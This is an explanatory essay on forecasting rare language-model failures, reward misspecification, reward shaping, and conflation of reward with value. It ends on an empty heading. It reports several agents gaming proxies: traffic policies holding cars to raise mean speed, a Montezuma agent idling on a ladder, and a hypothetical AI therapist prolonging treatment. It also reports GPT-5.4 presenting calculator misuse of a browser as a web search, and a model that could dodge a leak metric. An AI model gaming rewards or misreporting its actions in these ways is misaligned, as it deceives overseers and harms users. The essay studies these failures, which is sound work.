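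Reusing real conversations can make a test larger and more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes conversations with an earlier model, deletes the last reply, has the new model write another, and counts how often the new replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For kinds whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts cover only the kinds that involve disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those kinds, the method predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the existing tests.

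The method's median error was a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would misuse a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a larger sample would not correct.

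This method cannot reliably detect rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a run of a million.

### Forecasting the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from a test with no failures by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both produce refusals when tried once, even though one has a failure probability of 1 in a hundred and the other 1 in a billion. For a specific harmful sentence, the paper calculates the probability by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token in the sentence, without sampling any outputs.

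The next step is to extrapolate from the riskiest queries in the test. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries with a higher score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

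They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores, then set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for $\psi$. This gives the score that one query in $n$ should exceed, which they use as their forecast for the worst of $n$ queries.

In an invented test of 1,000 queries, let the tenth-highest elicitation probability be $10^{-8}$ and the highest $10^{-4}$. These stand for the worst query in 100 and the worst in 1,000. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent again:

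| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | Forecast |

The test would probably contain no harmful output, but according to the forecast, a deployment of 100,000 queries will include one that elicits harmful output about one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets one reply:

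$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The chance that a deployment produces at least one dangerous response can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce one. With 500,000 independent queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous response, the chance of at least one is about 99 percent.

The researchers tested the forecasts on several Claude models, using 100,000 model-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the worst result actually found among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. They were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.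 But the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues tested it on deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test, and real deployments can be much larger. Their queries were also independent, whereas real attackers learn from each other. If someone posts a prompt online that works one time in ten, and others send it 1,000 times, they will get 100 harmful outputs on average. An aggregate forecast that counted that prompt once would be far too low, even though the forecast for the worst query would be right.

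Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven language models they tried. They say that for a forecast to be accurate, the line must stay straight out to the size of the deployment, and the test must include the kinds of query that turn out to be riskiest. If one prompt in a hundred million belongs to an especially dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The scores of ordinary prompts may not help predict the scores of these.

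Better estimates for individual queries would help with a different problem, the large number of samples needed to measure elicitation probabilities when many different outputs would count as harmful. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a less safe version of the model, then weights each output by how likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, it can estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful output. But a precise probability for one query doesn't measure how often users will send similar queries. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often models use extreme amounts of computing resources, and its results varied substantially with the distribution of prompts.

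Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecasts become accurate, but a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. Training without a safeguard cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of a leak from 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block the parts of each training update that would directly raise a risk score. With this restriction, the forecasts improved and the highest leak probability fell sharply. They still recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training, because the model could lower its risk score by leaking the password later in the reply.

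## Averages over the wrong total in traffic control and web search

An average depends on which values go into it and how much each one counts. A trained policy can often change both, because its actions affect what there is to measure. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gave an early demonstration using a simulation of cars merging from a slip road onto a motorway. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can and slowing down when they get too close to the car ahead. A reinforcement-learning policy controls the rest. It receives the position and speed of each car it controls and of that car's nearest neighbours, and sets how hard the car accelerates or brakes. The designers wanted short journeys without much acceleration, but the reward used the mean speed of all the cars instead of journey time.

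Small policies learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger policies stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised the mean speed, because the motorway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the slip road, no longer had to make room. It also made the mean journey time much longer, because the stopped cars remained stuck.

Suppose 20 cars each have 2 km to drive. If all of them merge, everyone travels at 21 m/s and takes 95 seconds. If the policy holds two cars for ten minutes, the other 18 travel at 25 m/s and take 80 seconds, while the two held cars take 680 seconds. With all 20 on the road, the mean speed is

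$$\frac{18 \times 25 + 2 \times 0}{20} = 22.5 \text{ m/s}$$

which is better than 21. The mean journey time is

$$\frac{18 \times 80 + 2 \times 680}{20} = 140 \text{ seconds}$$

which is much worse than 95. A hold of less than about two and a half minutes would actually shorten the mean journey, because of the time it saves the other 18 drivers. But the mean speed at any moment is 22.5 whether the hold lasts ten seconds or ten hours.

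### Misweighting, ontological and scope errors

Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in four simulated tasks: traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They sorted the faults into three types:

| Type | Fault | Rewards tested | Rewards that lowered the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The right considerations with the wrong relative importance | 4 | 1 |
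| Ontological | A different quantity standing in for the same idea | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | The right quantity over only part of the relevant time or space | 1 | 1 |

In this scheme, a traffic reward that penalises lane changes too lightly is misweighted, while a pandemic reward that ignores the political damage from restrictions contains an ontological error. Nine cases are too few to show that one type of error is more dangerous than another.

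In four of the five harmful cases, the damage appeared suddenly because the policy switched strategies once the neural network exceeded a certain size. A "larger" network could still be small, since the policy that Pan and colleagues used as a trusted example for the mean speed task had a single hidden layer of four units. Of 23 policies of various sizes that they could clearly label, 7 were problematic.

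The scope error occurred in a variant of the same traffic task, where the reward measured speed only near the merge. This also led to a sudden shift, and 9 of 16 policies were problematic. In the invented example, if the two held cars stopped before the measured stretch, the measured mean speed would be 25 m/s. Holding them would then raise the measured mean by 4 m/s compared with merging, instead of 1.5 m/s.

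Detecting the bad policies automatically was difficult. Pan and colleagues compared each policy's choices with those of the trusted policy at regular intervals, then combined the differences into one suspicion score per run. When they averaged the differences, a problematic mean-speed policy scored higher than an acceptable one only 53 to 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Using the range of the differences instead raised this to 71 percent. For the policies rewarded for speed near the merge, the average worked better, at 75 percent compared with 57 percent for the range. Aggregation therefore mattered in the monitor as well as in the reward, and neither the average nor the range was best for every task.

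### Wrong quantity or wrong unit

Pan and colleagues class mean speed as an ontological error, because speed replaced journey time. If they are right, the designer chose the wrong quantity, and changing the unit would not help. One way to check is to keep speed as the quantity and average it differently:

| Measure | All merge | Two held for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed of the 20 cars at one moment | 21 m/s | 22.5 m/s |
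| Mean of the 20 cars' average speeds over their trips | 21 m/s | 22.8 m/s |
| Total distance divided by total time on the road | 21 m/s | 14.3 m/s |
| Mean journey time | 95 s | 140 s |

Averaging speed by trip still gives the wrong order. Each held car averages 2.9 m/s over its trip, but the mean of the 20 trip speeds is still higher with holding. Dividing total distance by total time gives the right order, because this mean speed weights each car by its time on the road. A car that takes 680 seconds counts 8.5 times as much as one that takes 80. If all cars drive the same distance $D$, the mean journey time is $D$ divided by this mean speed, so the two measures always give the same order.

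The mean-speed reward therefore has a granularity mismatch as well as a change of quantity. It describes one moment, while the target concerns whole journeys, and a plain mean over cars is the wrong way to combine the speed readings. In Pan and colleagues' terms, a measurement that stops before the held cars arrive could also count as a scope error, since scope covers time as well as space. Separating the granularity mismatch from the change of quantity is useful in practice, because a designer who thinks speed is the wrong quantity will look for something new to measure when the speed readings already contain the needed information.

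This correction does not protect every driver. If new cars kept arriving on the motorway during the ten-minute hold, about 135 would pass at full speed, and the mean journey time for all 137 cars would be 89 seconds, which is better than 95. Even the correct mean would then favour leaving two people stuck. In the simulator, the stopped car also blocks the cars behind it, so the total waiting time keeps growing. But anyone who thinks no driver should wait ten minutes needs another way to combine the journey times, such as taking the longest.

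### Why the proxy looked sound

Reward hacking can happen even when the proxy and true reward are positively correlated. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation across 30 runs of a policy, both early in training and at the policy's highest proxy reward. It was usually positive, including in cases where training on the proxy lowered the true reward. Mean speed at the merge was the exception, with a negative correlation.

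Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied the same traffic task and found a clear positive correlation. The two results are compatible because Laidlaw and colleagues correlated rewards at single moments of human-like driving, while Pan and colleagues correlated them across whole runs of policies in training. As with Robinson's persons and states, a correlation can have different signs at different levels, and here the driving also differed. A designer who checked mean speed against moments of ordinary traffic would have had good reason to approve it as a proxy.

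Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which in the traffic task imitates human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In the traffic task, the base policy had a true reward of −2.28 thousand, and training on mean speed alone reduced it to −57.38 thousand.

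Their remedy is to penalize a policy for departing from the base policy's occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. The usual penalty for language models compares the trained policy's choices with the base policy's one situation at a time, but in long tasks a small change in those choices can lead to very different situations. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so a policy that does so receives a large occupancy penalty.

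With this penalty the true reward rose to −1.15, close to the −0.93 from training on the true reward itself. The best penalty on choices did almost as well, at −1.29, so the traffic task is weak evidence that the finer comparison fails. The difference was larger for insulin dosing. Both penalty results come from trying several strengths and reporting the one with the best true reward, but a designer in the field could not see the true reward. With an occupancy penalty a quarter as strong as the best one, the true reward was still about −54.

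*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* goes further by not relying on the proxy at all outside familiar behaviour. It assumes the true reward could be any function with a given correlation to the proxy under the reference policy, and trains the controller to do well on the worst of these. The worst possible reward has no lower limit in situations the reference policy never reaches, so training strongly discourages the controller from entering them. This gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all the environments tested. But both methods would also discourage a good traffic strategy that human drivers never use.

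Another approach is to collect judgements at the level of the target. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) compares whole runs of the trained controller with those of a reference policy. From these comparisons, the method learns a correction to the original reward for each step, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high. At some stage of training, it significantly outperformed every alternative in the three tasks other than traffic control. In traffic control, it never significantly outperformed all the alternatives, though none beat it after the first round of comparisons. The comparisons came from a program with access to the true reward, so the experiment didn't test how well people could judge a run of 300 steps.

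Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked the language model Gemini 3 to write reward functions for highway driving, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing. Even when given an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the model often wrote a function no better aligned with that reward than when given no description. The researchers got better results by learning the reward from comparisons of imagined runs, each summarised by its totals over the whole run.

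### A fault that raised Bing's numbers

The managers of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, wanted a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search in the long term. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug gave some randomly chosen users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10 percent and revenue per user by over 30 percent.

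People who didn't find what they wanted searched again. They also clicked on more advertisements, which had become more relevant by comparison with the ordinary results. If Bing had judged experiments by these measures, it would have had a reason to make its search engine worse.

Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

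A session is a stretch of activity that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The number of users in an experiment doesn't measure quality, because the experimenter decides how many people get each version. When search improves, sessions per user should rise because satisfied people come back, and queries per session should fall because people need fewer attempts to find an answer.

Invented figures for 1,000 users show how these opposite movements can mislead:

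| Search results | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| Worse | 9.7 | 2.3 | 22,310 |
| Better | 10.5 | 1.8 | 18,900 |

The total ranks the worst version first and the best version last. At 2.3 queries per session, users would have to cut their sessions by 13 percent before the total fell below the original 20,000. The total might well fall that far over several years as people switched to a competitor, but an experiment lasting a few weeks would not show it.

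Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments. Kohavi and colleagues would minimise queries per session only on condition that users complete their tasks, since people also issue fewer queries when they give up. Similarly, an increase in revenue should count as an improvement only if it does not reduce engagement measures such as sessions per user.

### How long people take to leave

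Sessions per user can also mislead if the experiment is too short. In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) enrolled 2.2 million users of a large search engine in a 47-day experiment and gave about half of them a worse ranking. On the first day, queries per session were already higher in that group, at 3.66 compared with 3.57 in the other group.

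Sessions per user changed much more slowly. They rose for three days before starting to fall, perhaps because people came back to finish searches that had failed. The cumulative difference became statistically significant only after almost two weeks. A test that ended on the third day would have slightly favoured the worse ranking.

The effect on use was also small. People with the worse ranking used the search engine on 4.500 days on average, compared with 4.515 for the others, a difference of 0.3 percent that takes a very large experiment to detect. Song and colleagues found no sign that more people abandoned the search engine when given the worse ranking. One reason for the small effect is that many searches still had the same top three results, which are the ones most people look at.

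A quicker measure can help if it moves in the right direction. Song and colleagues counted a query as successful if the user clicked a result and stayed on it for more than 30 seconds. The success rate fell as soon as the ranking got worse. They also trained a model on features such as the share of queries without clicks, and it predicted with over 67 percent accuracy whether a user's engagement would drop.

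Google had a similar problem with advertisements. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that people who see poor advertisements learn to ignore later ones, so the revenue measured during an experiment can differ from the revenue after launch. They built a model that predicts the long-term effect from measures available early. Google used the findings to halve the amount of advertising on its mobile search pages. (Rewarding a chatbot for immediate ratings leaves out later effects in the same way.)

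### Comparing the repairs

Mean speed undercounts harm because a stopped car adds 0 m/s to the sum of speeds at each moment, however long its driver has waited. Weighting each car by its time on the road corrects this. Bing's query total has a different error, since a failed search adds a query and so counts as a success. Weighting queries by time would not turn that increase into a loss, so Bing had to separate the total into its factors and decide which way each should move.

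A completed task would be a better unit for search, just as a completed journey is for traffic. Kohavi and colleagues say they would use tasks per user if they had a good way to identify tasks. Sessions are a substitute that Bing can measure.

Splitting the measure into parts would also have helped diagnose the traffic problem. Separate averages for the two roads would have shown 25 m/s on the motorway and 0 on the slip road. But the designer would still have needed a rule for trading off one road against the other, which weighting by time provides.

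Both repairs could fail under stronger optimisation. Bing used sessions per user to choose between changes that its engineers had designed. A policy trained to maximise that metric might learn to withhold part of an answer so that the user had to return later, which would count as a second session. A traffic controller rewarded for total distance divided by total time could improve its score by keeping slow cars off the road, because their waiting time would not be counted. *RAST-MoE-RL* (2025) warns of a similar problem in ride-hailing, where a dispatch system penalised too heavily for pickup delays can learn to reject distant passengers.

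## Step-by-step bonuses for a goal that lies at the end

When the target is a completed journey, a single reward on arrival may come too rarely for an agent to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The proxy is then measured at each step and the target over the whole journey, with the step rewards combined in a discounted sum.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Balancing worked with a very sparse reward. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998), an article for Danish readers, Randløv describes an agent whose only feedback was a penalty for falling over. It learned to stay upright after about 500 falls on average. For the ride to the goal, they rewarded the agent for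 driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point. (Some later accounts have it circling the goal.)

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, reduces the problem to a bicycle moving along a row of four positions with the goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. A designer then adds a bonus of 3 for every move forward. If the bicycle goes forward and then back, it now receives 2 and then −1, so it returns to where it started with a net reward of 1 and can repeat the loop. Without discounting, enough repetitions add up to more than any reward at the goal.

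Subtracting 3 from the reward for every backward move removes the gain from going forward and back. That round trip then reduces the total reward by 2, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

### Paying for changes in a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

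$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over three steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)]$$

The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, and the $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ terms cancel in the same way, leaving only $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$. After $T$ steps the total is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, whatever route the agent took. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero as $T$ grows, so the bonuses change the return by $-\Phi(s_0)$. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

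*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains the name by analogy with physics. The energy needed to move through a gravitational field depends on the start and end points, not the path, so nobody can gain energy by walking in a circle.

For a worked example, let the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 0. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, drop the cost of moving, and let arrival pay 10. From the second position, a move forward earns a bonus of 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 2.4. The move back then earns 0.9 × 3 − 6 = −3.3, which discounting turns into −2.97, so the loop loses 0.57. These are the returns for three routes from the second position:

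| Route | True return | With 3 per forward move | With potential-based bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 8.10 | 13.80 | 5.10 |
| One loop, then the goal | 6.56 | 14.18 | 3.56 |
| Loops forever | 0 | 15.79 | −3.00 |

The plain bonus reverses the correct order of the routes. The potential-based bonuses lower every return by 3, the potential of the starting position.

The discount factor in the formula is easy to leave out. If the designer sets the bonus to $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the bicycle gets 3 for going forward and loses 3 one step later, but discounting reduces that loss to 2.7, so each loop yields a net gain of 0.3. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, notes that its generated rewards do not enforce the discount correction and so have no guarantee.

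*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual steps in a loop can still earn positive bonuses under the safe formula. If every state has a potential of −10 and the discount factor is 0.9, each step earns −9 + 10 = 1, even when the agent stands still. Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses total 10 under every policy. If the run instead ends in a state with potential 0, the last step earns 10, and the discounted total is again 10 no matter when the run ends. An ordinary bonus of 1 per step, without that final 10, rewards an agent for delaying the end.

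Ending states need care for the same reason. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee for runs of finite length requires every ending state to have a potential of 0. Suppose the bicycle can fall over at the fourth position, ending the run, and the designer gives the fallen bicycle a potential of 9. From the second position, riding there and falling has a shaped return of 3.56. If the prize at the goal were 5 instead of 10, riding straight to the goal would have a shaped return of 1.05, so the agent would learn to fall over beside the goal.

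### What the guarantee covers

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. If a bonus does not have the potential-based form, there is some environment and some reward for which no policy that is best with the bonus is best without it. Such a bonus can still be harmless in some environments. The plain bonus of 3 would do no damage on a one-way street, where the bicycle can't go back to collect it again. A designer who uses such a bonus needs to be right about the features of the environment that make it harmless.

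Jenner and colleagues proved that the potential-based form is still the only one that is safe for every reward when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, provided the agent might be able to choose among the remaining moves. A designer with one particular goal in mind may have more freedom.

The guarantee also covers only the ranking of policies. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, because it can steer exploration away from the useful parts of the environment. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that starts with the potential added to its initial estimates of each action's value makes the same updates as one that receives the bonuses. The potential therefore acts as a first guess that experience eventually overrides. Müller and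 Kudenko (2025) found that how much the guess helps depends on the agent's other starting estimates, and that adding a constant to the potential can make it more effective.

The practical gains vary. Ng and colleagues reported substantial reductions in learning time, but *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster. However, the potential-based bonuses were much less sensitive to changes in their size than ordinary ones.

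Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value $V^*(s)$, the return an agent can expect from state $s$ if it acts as well as possible from then on. With this potential, the agent only has to look one step ahead. A designer who knew $V^*$ exactly would have little need to train an agent, so real potentials are rough estimates of it.

### Paying for promise at every step

Value is harmless as a potential but can be disastrous as a reward. Suppose a chest with 10 coins is a few steps away and there is no discounting. Every state on the way has a value of 10, because the agent can still get the coins. If a designer pays the agent the value of its current state at each step, it earns 10 per step for standing next to the unopened chest. Value already contains all the rewards to come, so adding it up over steps counts the same future many times. (The same can happen when someone sums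 the scores of a learned judge that rates each step of a solution by its chance of success.)

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, define this error precisely. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if, for some $c > 0$, some $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1,

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $c$ and $k$ only rescale and shift the proxy, and $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. When $\beta = 1$, the proxy is pure value. Marklund and colleagues judge policies by their long-run average reward per step, so their $V^*$ adds up future rewards after subtracting the best achievable average from each.

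Their example has three states. In the common state, which has a reward of 0, an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ per step. It then reaches the instrumental goal, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the terminal goal, which has a large reward $M$, and from there it returns to the common state. The best policy always moves, and averages

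$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

The worst moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average of −1.

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $M = 100$, the best average is 4.5. Measured from the common state, the instrumental goal has a value of 90 and the terminal goal a value of 95.5. The instrumental goal is worth so much because an agent there has already finished the long wait in the common state. Mixing a little of this value into the reward gives the following, with the common state at 0 throughout:

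| Reward used | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal | Average if always moving | Average if staying at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 100 | 4.50 | −1 |
| Proxy, $\beta = 0.05$ | 3.55 | 99.78 | 4.70 | 3.55 |
| Proxy, $\beta = 0.10$ | 8.10 | 99.55 | 4.89 | 8.10 |

At 5 percent conflation, the best policy is still to keep moving, but at 10 percent the proxy is highest for the policy with the lowest true reward. The switch happens at about 6.3 percent. A reviewer looking at the proxy in the last row would probably approve it, because it still gives over twelve times as much reward for the terminal goal as for the instrumental one.

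Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation $\beta$, however small, leads to the worst policy once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The proof, in the extended version of their paper, takes $\epsilon$ below $\beta/3$ and $M$ above $9/\beta^2$. For 1 percent conflation, that means an $\epsilon$ below 0.0033 and an $M$ above 90,000. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since the 10 percent case fails with an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 and an $M$ of only 100. But the theorem holds the degree of conflation fixed while the environment varies. In any one environment of this kind, a small enough degree of conflation does no harm. When $M$ is very large, the threshold for harm is close to $\epsilon$, so the harder it is to get back to the goal, the less conflation it takes to cause the failure.

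Using the same values as a potential would have been safe. Without discounting, the agent would get a bonus of 90 for reaching the instrumental goal, 5.5 for moving on and −95.5 for returning to the common state, which add up to 0. It would get no bonus for staying at the instrumental goal, only the true reward of −1.

Marklund and colleagues expect problems when an agent can't often return to rewarding states but can easily stay in states that only lead to them. Their best real example is from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the game using rewards learned from human feedback, and it climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. The agent kept receiving reward for being about to succeed, and finishing the level would have ended that reward.

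A hypothetical case with higher stakes involves therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which patients practice resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI therapist whose reward was learned from professional transcripts might get credit for each short success. A cured patient leaves and brings no more credit, so the best policy under that reward could be to repeat one-minute exercises indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues concede that a competent provider would notice and fix the problem. They also say their definition is probably too strict for real systems, since a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value.

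### What people judge in a short clip

Conflation can arise even if nobody designs a bonus. When a reward model learns from people's choices between two short segments of an agent's behaviour, developers usually assume that people compare each segment's total reward. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple reason to doubt this, using the example of a robot that has to cross a grid to a treasure, the only square with a reward. If neither segment reaches the treasure, both totals are 0, but most people would prefer the segment in which the robot gets closer.

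Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024 that people add the value of the segment's last state to the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues have studied another possibility, that people judge regret, meaning how far a segment fell short of the best that was possible from its first state. When actions have predictable results and there is no discounting,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{sum of rewards} + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

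These models can disagree about the same pair. Suppose each move costs 1 and the treasure is worth 10, so a robot $d$ steps away is in a state with a value of $10 - d$:

| Segment | Sum of rewards | Sum plus value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 8 steps away to 7 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| From 3 steps away to 4 | −1 | 5 | 2 |

The segments have the same summed reward. The second has a higher value at the end because the robot finishes nearer the treasure, but the first has lower regret because the robot made the right move.

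If people judge regret and the reward model scores individual moves, then with enough varied comparisons each move's score becomes minus its regret. This is the move's optimal advantage, which compares it with the best move available. In the setting above, it equals $r + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, the true reward plus a potential-based bonus with $V^*$ as the potential. Ng and colleagues showed that such a bonus leaves the best policies unchanged. If people instead judge by the value at the end, the model learns $r + V^*(s')$, which lacks the subtraction of $V^*(s)$ and conflates reward with value.

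Marklund and colleagues summarise a 2024 paper in which Knox and colleagues made the same observation about the optimal advantage and then tested learned approximations of it. Agents trained on these approximations did poorly in a set of tasks with a definite end. One likely reason is error in the estimates. The exact advantage is never above 0, so an agent can't gain by delaying, but if errors make the scores around a loop add up to slightly more than 0, the agent can again gain by circling endlessly.

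People who judge regret can still produce a conflated reward if the comparisons and the reward model have the wrong form. When both segments are single moves from the same state, $V^*(\text{start})$ is the same for both and drops out of the comparison, so a reward model that scores only states cannot subtract it. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of this kind linking all the states, such a model learns $V^*$ plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In their three-state example with $\epsilon = 0.05$, this leads to the worst policy whenever $M$ exceeds about 1.06. With longer segments, the model learns a mixture of reward and value, which can still lead to a bad policy.

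As a remedy, Marklund and Van Roy propose learning a reward function and a value function together from the same choices, then training the agent only on the reward. This depends on separating the two accurately. Marklund and colleagues doubt that perfect separation is feasible, and their theorem shows that even a small error in the separation can matter.

### Goals that step rewards cannot express

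In the cases so far, a reward for single steps could express the goal, and the difficulty was to avoid spoiling that reward. However, Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that some goals defined over whole trajectories cannot be expressed as step rewards on the states a designer has been given.

Suppose a robot paints two doors, each black or white, and the owner wants them to match but doesn't care which colour they are. When the robot reaches the second door, its state does not record what it did to the first. Let $w_1$ and $b_1$ be the rewards for painting the first door white or black, and $w_2$ and $b_2$ the rewards for the second. The matching results have returns of $w_1 + w_2$ and $b_1 + b_2$, and the mixed results have returns of $w_1 + b_2$ and $b_1 + w_2$. The two matching returns add up to the same total as the two mixed returns, so the matching results can't both beat the mixed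 ones. Discounting doesn't help, since it only shrinks the rewards for the second door.

A designer could reward white paint alone and get two white doors, which the owner would accept. But under this reward, two black doors score lower than one door of each colour. If the robot had only enough white paint for one door, it would paint one white and the other black.

Adding memory to the state solves the problem. If the state at the second door includes the colour of the first, the designer can give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Adding the number of readings and their running total to the state likewise makes it possible to reward keeping average blood glucose near 120, a goal that no sum of scores for single readings can express.

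Tracking progress in the state increases the number of states, and the agent may have to learn separately what to do in each. Ng and colleagues tested shaping on a grid where an agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The state had to include how many flags the agent had collected, from none to four, which turns 100 states into 500 on a grid of 100 squares. If the agent could collect the flags in any order, the state would have to include which ones it had, and four flags would require 1,600 states. With 20 flags, the fixed order needs 2,100 states and the free order about 105 million.

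Memory also lets the designer define a better potential. Klassen explains that one potential in the flag task was the negative of the estimated number of steps still needed, based on how many flags the agent had collected. If the whole trip takes about 10 steps, the potential rises from −9 with no flags to −1 with all four. Each flag raises it by 2, and because the agent never loses a flag, it can't get that increase twice.

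When the goal comes from people's judgements, the designer may not know what past information the state should include. Van Roy points out that people may keep track of a situation differently from the agent. A reward model then has to learn both which parts of the past people consider and how they weigh them.

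## Adding up step scores in mathematical reasoning

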